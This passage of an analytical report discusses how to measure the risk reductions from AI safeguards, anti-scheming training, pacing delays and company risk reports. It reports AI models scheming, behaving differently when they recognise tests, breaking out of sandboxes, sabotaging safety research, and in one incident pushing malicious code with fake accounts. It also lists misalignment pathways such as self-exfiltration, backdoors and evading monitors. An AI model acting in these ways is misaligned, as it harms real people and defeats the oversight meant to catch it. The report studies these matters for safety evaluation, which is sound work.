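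- uplift from the unprotected model = U − I
- reduction from the safeguard = U − S
- uplift that remains = S − I

If 7% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 14% with the unprotected model and 9% with the protected one, the safeguard lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points and leaves an uplift of 2 points over the internet. If the unprotected model gives no uplift, the trial will show no benefit from the safeguard, however good it is.

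Active Site's trial had no such group, because its models ran without safety classifiers (the filters that detect and block dangerous requests) throughout. It isn't clear that anyone has run a trial with all three groups. One obstacle is the number of people needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a safeguard that lowers the success rate from 14% back to 7%, researchers would need about 300 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had. If the safeguard removed only half of the uplift, they would need almost 1,400 in each. A trial with easier tasks would need fewer people, but the tasks would be less like a real attacker's work.

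Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 would suit a controlled trial of safeguards because *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations can get Mythos with looser ones. Randomly assigning novices to one or the other would come close to isolating the effect of the safeguards. However, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Fable blocks a biology request, an older model without the newest capabilities answers instead. The trial would therefore measure the combined effect of the filter and the substitute model, which is what users encounter in practice.

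Without a trial, outsiders have to rely on indirect figures. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. Outsiders can't tell from this figure whether Anthropic is right, because blocks would fall if the filter stopped fewer legitimate requests or if it missed more dangerous ones.

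Even a three-group trial would probably overstate the protection against determined attackers, since most volunteers won't spend weeks trying to defeat a filter. Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, do try to defeat safeguards. They needed several hours to find a general way round one model's safeguards, compared with minutes for the previous generation. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement from December 2025, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement but adds that testers could still bypass every system they tested. Several hours of work is a minor obstacle to a group that has planned an attack for a year, though a serious one to a casual user. AISI also tested removing dangerous material from the training data of openly released biology models. This safeguard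 was effective, but might not survive further training by someone who has downloaded the model.

### Testing a model before and after

AI models are better experimental subjects than people in one respect. Researchers can copy a model, apply an intervention to only one of the copies and give both the same tasks.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, came close to this in September 2025 with *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules against covert action and deception and reason about them before acting. They then counted covert acts, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately failing a test, across 26 evaluations that differed from the training material. The rate fell from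 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, a relative reduction of about 97% in both.

Each model served as its own comparison, so the difference comes from the added training and not from a different design or a larger training budget. What the training changed is less certain. The models sometimes reasoned that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this made them act covertly less often. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, concludes that the improvement partly reflects recognition of tests "rather than genuine alignment". So the training reduced covert behaviour in the tests, but its effect in ordinary use could be much smaller.

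Most public comparisons involve two different models, which is a much weaker design. Anthropic, for example, tested whether its models would break out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. That is a reduction of almost 36 percentage points, or 92% in relative terms.

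Those are large differences, but nobody can attribute them to a particular safety measure. Mythos 5.1 came between the two models, and each new version may bring different training data, new abilities and several changes to safety training at once. Opus 5.5, a separate Anthropic model, scored 3.3%, which suggests that the newer models have something in common, but we can't tell what it is from the score. Selection also affects the comparison, because Mythos 5 attracted attention for behaving unusually badly, and the successor to such a model will tend to look better even if its developer's safety methods haven't improved. To find the effect of one measure, Anthropic would have to train two copies from the same starting point, one with the measure and one without, and preferably repeat this several times, since training runs vary.

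Greater general ability can also be mistaken for better safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined many language models' results on standard ability tests into a single capability score, and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with it. A model that knows more facts, for example, will usually do better on a test of truthfulness, even if nobody has tried to make it more honest. The researchers called it safetywashing when developers present such gains as progress on safety, and recommended benchmarks whose scores don't simply rise with capability.

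Since then, testers have paid more attention to what models do when they have a chance to misbehave, and more capable models can do worse on these tests. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In April, AISI had found Anthropic's Mythos Preview about twice as likely as the older Opus 4.6 to continue sabotaging safety research. So testers can choose tests that don't reward general ability. But more capable models also tend to be better at recognising when they are being tested, which can still make them look safer than they are.

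### When models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the most serious threat to these experiments. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by not telling patients whether they received the drug or a placebo. A tester would like to go further and hide the experiment itself from the model.

AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before release and reported in December 2026 that, in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

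A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let a be the share of runs that the model recognises as tests, f₁ its failure rate in those runs and f₂ its failure rate in the others. The tester sees only the average:

observed rate = a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₂

The largest possible value of f₂ comes from assuming that the model never fails when it recognises a test. Suppose testers observe failures in 3% of runs and the model recognises 90% of runs as tests. All the failures could then have happened in the remaining 10%, where the failure rate would be 3 / 10, or 30%. The bound rises steeply with the share of recognised runs:

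| Runs recognised as tests | Highest failure rate in the other runs, if 3% fail overall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 96% | 75% |
| 97% or more | 100% |

These are upper limits, and the same 3% is also compatible with no failures in the unrecognised runs, if every failure happened in a recognised one. The failure rate in real use can also differ from f₂, because a model may sometimes misclassify real work as a test. If f₂ is 30% and the model misclassifies a fifth of its real tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those, it will fail in 24% of its real tasks.

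The same reasoning applies to the fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox. Recognition in 92% of the runs would explain the entire fall if Mythos 5 recognised none of the tests, and if Mythos 5.2 behaves as badly as Mythos 5 when it thinks a situation is real but never misbehaves when it suspects a test.

Whether recognition of the tests could explain the whole improvement depends on what counts as recognition. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from the system card. During an automated audit, Anthropic's investigators examined each model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. They found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. If 43% was also the share in the sandbox tests, recognition alone would have reduced the failure rate from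 39% to about 22%, and something else must account for the rest. AISI's 96% would be more than enough to explain the whole improvement, but a model can consider that it might be in a test without this affecting what it does. The 39%, 43% and 96% figures come from different sets of tests, so the calculation isn't conclusive. It does make it unlikely that recognition explains the whole improvement, unless passing suspicion changes behaviour much more than Anthropic's measure suggests.

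The post's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often its models notice a test, but hardly estimates how much, or even in which direction, this changes their behaviour. That is a fair complaint because, in the algebra above, *a* is of little use without some idea of the difference between f₁ and f₂.

Apollo Research examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no extreme misbehaviour. But Apollo didn't think its results were much evidence either way, because the models so often mentioned that they might be in a test, according to the system card that Ivanov quotes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

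### The July 2026 incident and its replay

In July 2026 AISI accidentally learned how a model behaves when its actions affect real people. The institute was testing whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It deliberately ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

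AISI then recreated the situation in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reported that telling the model its target was a real person unconnected to the test didn't lower the rate of attacks.

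Mythos 5 behaved badly while asserting that it was in a test, which fits poorly with the usual account of evaluation awareness, in which a model behaves well because it suspects a test. In the terms used above, f₁ was far from zero, so the upper limits in the table would be much too high for a model like this. If 3% of all runs failed and the model recognised 90% of runs as tests, a failure rate of 2% in the recognised runs would imply a rate of 12% in the others, while a failure rate of 3% in the recognised runs would imply the same rate in the others.

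A model that believes it is in a simulation might even behave worse, because it thinks nobody will get hurt. Tests would then exaggerate the danger. The replay provides some evidence against this, since the attacks continued when the researchers described the target as real. The model's talk of simulation therefore looks more like an excuse for the attacks than their cause. But the model may not have believed the researchers, in which case the replay can't show how its beliefs affected its behavior.

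Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay and more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The replay compared different models, so it can't separate the two explanations any better than the sandbox tests can.

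Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even if the model concluded that nothing in the test was real. This seems right, because a model that attacks people in a simulation on a poor excuse has shown that it will accept poor excuses, and in July the targets were real people. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested deserves less weight, because a safe model and a deceptive one would both behave well.

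### Experiments on awareness itself

Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that the models studied couldn't reliably distinguish from real deployment. In April 2026, AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it said it still couldn't rule out that the models' awareness of being tested had affected the results. It had also tried only a limited number of scenarios, which could easily miss a rare failure.

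Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can test the effect of awareness on behaviour more directly. They can try to suppress the model's representation of being in a test, a technique known as steering, and run the same scenarios with and without the change. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access, partly because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. If suppressing awareness also disturbs other parts of the model, that disturbance might cause a rise in failures. To check for this, researchers could add a placebo, a further set of runs that suppresses an unrelated concept to the same degree.

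Researchers could combine the two comparisons to find out how much a safety measure achieves when a model believes its actions are real. They would train one copy of a model with the measure and one without, then test both copies with and without suppressing their awareness of being tested. If the measure cut the failure rate from 20% to 2% without suppression, but only from 24% to 15% with it, the measure would remove 90% of failures in an ordinary test and about 38% when the model believes the situation is real. The second figure is the better guide to the measure's effect after release.

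## Models that calculate risk step by step

An experiment might show that a safeguard lowers the share of novices who complete a laboratory procedure, but it can't show how much less likely an epidemic becomes. Analysts try to estimate that with risk models. They split a path to disaster into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. They do this with and without the intervention, and the difference between the two results is the estimated risk reduction.

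Take an invented path with three steps. Each year there is a 20% chance that a would-be attacker gets an AI model's help with a weapon, a 10% chance that this person then manages to build it, and a 5% chance that the resulting attack becomes a catastrophe. The annual risk along this path is

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%

The second and third probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A safeguard that halves the first probability, from 0.2 to 0.1, also halves the risk, to 0.05%, an absolute reduction of 5 basis points.

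*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard ways to lay out such paths. An event tree starts with an event, such as an attacker asking for help, and branches at each step according to what happens next. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each branch, then adds up the results for the branches that end in disaster. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Both methods come from older industries such as nuclear power.

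### When attackers switch to another model

The risk halves only if everyone the safeguard blocks gives up. If 70% of them instead switch to an unprotected model that is just as useful, the first factor falls by 3 percentage points rather than 10, to 0.17. The risk is then 0.085%, a fall of 15% instead of 50%, or 1.5 basis points instead of 5.

More generally,

relative reduction = s × (1 − d × r)

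where s is the share of attackers the safeguard blocks, d is the share of those who switch, and r is how likely the substitute is to lead to a catastrophe compared with the original model. In the example r was 1. If the substitute is half as useful, the reduction is 32.5%. If everyone switches and the substitute is equally good, the safeguard achieves nothing.

A developer can estimate s by testing its own product, but d and r depend on what other developers offer and change over time. If openly available models catch up with the protected one, r rises towards 1, and the safeguard reduces the risk by less each year even though it works as well as before.

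*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a model of this kind. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) The model calculates the annual risk with no AI assistant, with an assistant that has no safeguards, and with the protected assistant, using tests of how much effort it takes to get round the safeguards. A trial of a safeguard would compare the same three conditions. To allow for displacement, an analyst would have to include other companies' assistants in all three calculations.

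### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has applied its method most thoroughly to cyberattacks. It calculates the expected damage per year from one kind of attack as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

Modest increases in these factors can multiply into a large increase in expected damage. Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises those figures to 120 groups, 15 attempts, a 3% success rate and $1.2 million per success, the expected damage rises to $64.8 million. A safeguard that only returned the success rate to 2% would lower it to $43.2 million, leaving just over half of the damage AI added.

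Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind, for scenarios such as ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. They split each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Their inputs range from measurements to pure judgement:

| Input | Source | Data or judgement |
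|---|---|---|
| The four factors with little or no use of AI | Threat reports and past cases, checked by an expert for each scenario | Mixed |
| How good AI is at hacking | Scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench | Data |
| How a given score changes each factor | Nine security experts for one scenario, and language models playing the part of experts | Judgement |

The AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimated risk was significantly higher still for a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increase, and neither amateurs nor skilled groups consistently gained more from AI.

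The third row of the table is the weakest part of the method. The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the human ones but often predicted less uplift in quantities. They were also more confident than the humans, especially about very capable AI. Both kinds of estimate are therefore least reliable for the advanced systems that cause the most concern. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but hope that publishing them will show experts where they disagree.

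That is a reasonable aim, and cybersecurity is a good field for it because attacks are common. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and the damage hardly changed, the model would look wrong. The test would be rough, because there is little data on how much of the harm is due to AI. The nine models also estimate only how much AI adds to the risk. To estimate how much a particular safeguard reduces it, someone would have to judge how the safeguard changes each of the four factors and how many attackers would use something else instead.

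### GovAI's model of bioterrorism

Biological attacks are much rarer, so a model of them depends more on judgement. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for GovAI, considers only the risk that one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. It estimates how much that risk would rise if AI systems passed two tests. They would pass the first if a randomised trial found that AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. They would pass the second if a panel of experts rated attack plans made with AI's help as satisfactory.

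The model has six inputs, some of which differ between biologists with a doctorate and laboratory training, people with a science or engineering degree, and everyone else:

| | Today's baseline | After AI passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people (biologists / graduates / others) | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | Unchanged |
| Share able to synthesise a virus | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% |
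| Share who would try in a year, per million | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | Unchanged |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | Unchanged |
| **Annual probability of an epidemic** | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| **Expected deaths per year** | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The sixth input, for attackers whom the authorities catch or stop, is also the same in both columns. The last two rows are medians from a simulation, so they don't equal the product of the central inputs. For example, 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750, but the table shows 2,000.

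Only the first row is close to being data. For the rest, Righetti drew on past attacks, comparable events in other fields, expert interviews and a forecasting survey. Researchers could measure at least part of the second row with larger versions of Active Site's trial. The top of that trial's 95% interval corresponds to an increase of about 11 percentage points in the success rate, slightly more than Righetti's threshold, although the tasks and participants differed.

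No trial could measure the third row, where Righetti assumes that AI would double the share of people without a biology doctorate who try to make a virus in a given year. If AI left that share unchanged, those people would contribute half as much to the risk after the thresholds as they do in the table. The result therefore depends heavily on a guess about what motivates a few people in a hundred million.

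Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, reviewed the report and gave their own figures. Their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and the number of deaths they expected rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These figures are fairly close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had seen his analysis, so their agreement is weaker support than the same figures from people who hadn't.

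The model also gives an upper limit on what a safeguard could achieve against this danger. A perfect safeguard would bring the annual probability from 1.0% back to 0.15%, a reduction of 85 basis points. If 70% of the people it blocked could get equally good coaching elsewhere, the reduction would be about 26 basis points. The historical record can't be used to confirm the baseline, because fifty years without such an epidemic would put the upper bound on the annual risk at about 6%, well above both of Righetti's estimates.

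### How errors spread through the result

Righetti's central estimates have very wide ranges. The 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% a year for the baseline and 0.15% to 13% after the thresholds. Much of this width comes from multiplying several uncertain numbers.

SaferAI asks its experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each input, and fits a probability distribution to the answers. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every input from these distributions and calculates the risk. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total risk estimate is.

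Suppose each factor in the three-step example has a 90% range, on a logarithmic scale, from one-third of the estimate to three times the estimate. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the final 90% range is a factor of 6.7 either way, from 0.015% to 0.67%. But an analyst who underestimates AI at one step may underestimate it at every step. If the three errors always go together, the final range is a factor of 27 either way, from about 0.004% to 2.7%.

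If a safeguard is certain to halve the first factor, it halves the risk wherever the true values fall in these ranges. But if the errors are independent, the absolute reduction could be anywhere from less than 1 basis point to about 34 basis points. Righetti's two ranges share much of their uncertainty, so their overlap doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

A different problem arises when the steps depend on each other. Suppose an attack has two technical steps and attackers pass each one 10% of the time on average. Multiplying gives a 1% chance of passing both. But suppose one attacker in ten is skilled and passes each step 55% of the time, while the others pass each step 5% of the time. The averages are still 10%, but the chance of passing both steps is 3.25%, because more than half of the attackers who pass the first step are skilled.

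Analysts can handle this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which others, with probabilities attached. Here, skill would be a variable that affects both steps. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that cyber risks are especially interdependent because an attack on one system can spread to others connected to it. A Bayesian network helps only if the analyst knows, or can guess, how strongly the variables influence each other.

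Ignoring dependence can also make safeguards look much better than they are. If a filter and a monitor each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. But if they miss the same attacks because the same trick defeats both, 10% get through.

A model also cannot include a path to catastrophe that nobody has thought of. This is a particular problem for loss of control, because there are no past disasters to draw the steps from. SaferAI intends its method to cover loss of control too, but has tested it mainly on cyberattacks, which security experts have been cataloguing for years. An estimate for a few chosen scenarios is best read as applying only to them, not to the total risk from AI.

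### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Some interventions aim to gain time before AI becomes dangerous, without closing off the paths to disaster. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced two of them. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.) The company would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the wait could get longer over time.

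*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had made the general case for slowing down in September, giving two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if developers used the time to advance alignment.

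In the same essay, Amodei says he thinks the time would be useful now but would not have been in 2023, when models were too weak to show deception or carry out cyberattacks and safety researchers had little to study. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added that the size of the risk depends on people's choices and that the right ones could make it very small. Amodei still opposes a complete halt because he thinks it is infeasible, would sacrifice great benefits and could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

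The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The 14-day wait would gain more time if Anthropic kept it up throughout the "takeoff", the period when AI rapidly accelerates its own development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to calculate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence (ASI). Both posts also examined the longer wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of all frontier developers.

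| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
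| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The pretraining delay gains so little time because Anthropic can keep researching better methods during the six weeks and use them when the run starts in January. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls this build-up of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang" and gives it as a reason not to block training itself. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) welcome the idea of a cap on pretraining progress, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, but they also favour other measures over it.

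A waiting period slows the use of AI to build better AI with every new model, so the estimated delay grows from one milestone to the next. The delay is limited because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, roughly estimated a delay of 84 days by assuming six more generations of models with a full 14 days lost each time, and considered even that hopelessly inadequate. The 37 days from the more detailed model equal between two and three full waiting periods.

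The two sets of estimates are consistent, but they aren't independent because both come from the same model. If it overestimates how much AI speeds up research, both will be wrong in the same direction. Lifland describes the figures for the longer wait as medians of wide distributions. They also rest on the generous assumption that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic's commitment covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", so frequent small upgrades might not be covered. If the wait were counted from an early version of a model, much of it could also pass before training finished.

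The dates behind these estimates are even less certain than the delays. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the AI Futures model in which AI is slower to learn which research results will prove valuable outside the laboratory. Replacing the AI Futures Project's assumption of quicker learning with this one moves the date by which AI could do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month shift is about five times as long as the delay to superintelligence from a 60-day wait. The estimated delays may be more reliable than the dates because the same assumptions apply with and without the wait, but they are unlikely to be accurate to the day.

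### From days of delay to lower risk

None of these figures is yet a reduction in risk, because a delay only postpones the catastrophe unless people use the extra time to prepare. To convert a delay into a risk reduction, an analyst needs to know how much safer each additional day of preparation makes the world.

Suppose that one more year of preparation would lower the probability of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and that each day contributes equally. Three days are then worth

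2 × 3 / 365 ≈ 0.016 percentage points

or 1.6 basis points. The 2 is a judgement. None of the models above provides it, and the answer is proportional to it:

| Delay | If a year is worth 0.5 points | If a year is worth 2 points | If a year is worth 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.08 |
| 4 weeks | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 37 days | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 126 days | 0.17 | 0.69 | 3.5 |

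Amodei and Lifland would probably choose different columns. Amodei expects a well-used year or two to reduce the risk greatly. Lifland thinks making it very small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He doesn't expect the United States to stay that far ahead of China, so he thinks a slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement.

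The calculation also simplifies by treating every day as equally valuable. If Amodei is right that safety researchers need powerful models to study, a week spent testing a dangerous new model could be worth more than a month spent waiting for it. That favours the 14-day wait, which begins when the new model already exists. But some safety projects may take years and yield nothing until they are finished. In that case, a few extra days would usually make no difference, though they would occasionally let a project finish in time.

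The figure of 2 to 3 days also leaves out the main purpose of the pretraining delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Amodei's essay saying that Anthropic wanted time to protect its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. If, for example, the extra security work lowered the chance of theft by 1 percentage point, and a theft would raise the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points, the work would reduce that risk by 0.03 percentage points, almost twice as much as the three days would.

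The effect on competitors could be even larger. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could therefore lose six weeks to its rivals even though dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. If this makes a less careful company 1 percentage point more likely to take the lead, and the risk is 5 points higher when such a company leads, the delay adds 0.05 points to the risk. With these invented numbers, the three effects together increase the risk by about 0.004 points. If a less careful company becomes only half a point more likely to take the lead, they reduce the risk by about 0.021 points.

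## Companies' risk reports and outside reviews of them

In a risk report, an AI company rates how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, describes its protections and sets out its evidence. The company knows far more about its models than any outsider but has a commercial interest in a reassuring answer, so outside reviewers have begun to check companies' arguments. The ratings are for p₁, the risk with existing safeguards in place, so they don't measure how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

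Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* (2026) in February and a second *Risk Report* (2026) in August. The August report is 186 pages long and covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that only Anthropic's staff use. It considers the dangers of misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions or basic ethics), the automation of research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons.

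Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk has risen gradually. In a pilot report on two 2025 models, the company called the risk very low but not negligible. The February report also rated it very low. In April, after building the stronger Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it rated the risk "low".

### How Anthropic argues that misalignment risk is low

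The August report defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations, minus the harm that safeguards prevent. A computation can count as misaligned even if nobody could observe it, for instance when a model schemes internally but gives a harmless-looking answer.

Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could deliberately do poor safety research, either generally or on selected projects. It could plant backdoors in code for later models to use, or poison their training data. It could copy itself out of the company and operate independently, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

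The report then divides misalignment by whether Anthropic already has reason to think it exists. It divides the unknown kind again. Pervasive misalignment appears across a wide range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the risk is

probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

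This resembles the event trees used to model cyberattacks, except that Anthropic fills in words instead of numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since examples exist | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, rated jointly with harm | Rated jointly with probability | Low |

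Readers can't multiply "very low" by "somewhat low" to get a single figure for the risk. If "very low" meant 0.1% to 2% and "somewhat low" meant 20% to 50%, the product could be anywhere from 0.02% to 1%. Two readers could accept every rating in the table and still reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of 50.

Anthropic extends the argument to all misalignment risk by also claiming that the eight pathways cover enough of the danger and that nobody is likely to have made a model misaligned on purpose. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a detailed commentary, accepts many of the individual ratings but rejects the claim about the pathways. Anthropic chose the eight and then explained how it deals with each, so its success with them is little evidence that it has dealt with dangers it didn't think of. The misalignment section also excludes honest mistakes and sloppy work. Mowshowitz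 considers this a serious omission, because much of the damage in the events at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face attack was incidental to what the AI agents were trying to do.

Anthropic says its arguments probably still support a rating of "very low", but that it chose "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain. The rating therefore reflects both the estimated risk and the company's confidence in that estimate. If Anthropic returns to "very low" next year, readers won't be able to tell from the rating alone whether the models have become safer or the company has become more confident in its estimate.

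### When finding nothing counts as evidence

Several of Anthropic's claims rest on not having seen signs of trouble. For example, the company argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, in part because nobody found it in earlier models with similar training. Such arguments depend on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (the ability to plan and act against oversight without leaving evidence). Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

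Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and monitoring then finds nothing. The probability falls to about 1% if monitoring would have caught the problem 90% of the time, but only to about 7% if the model is good enough at hiding that monitoring would have caught it just 30% of the time.

Anthropic has had trouble finding even misbehaviour that nobody was hiding. During cybersecurity tests, a configuration error connected its models to the open internet, and some of them broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff discovered a fourth incident in that set in August, while assembling files for an outside reviewer. In February, Anthropic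 had rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as very low without knowing that an early version of the model had been involved in this incident in January.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. This search provides much better evidence than the first, but it came after the August report. The report also came before Anthropic examined the transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July, when Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations.

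Anthropic makes a more hopeful argument about repeated attempts. A model trying to cause serious harm would probably have to try many times, and some attempts would happen where the company monitors its models. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 15% chance of detection, the company would detect at least one of them 96% of the time. But a single fault that switches off the monitoring could hide all 20.

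### Low risk from weak models or from good safeguards

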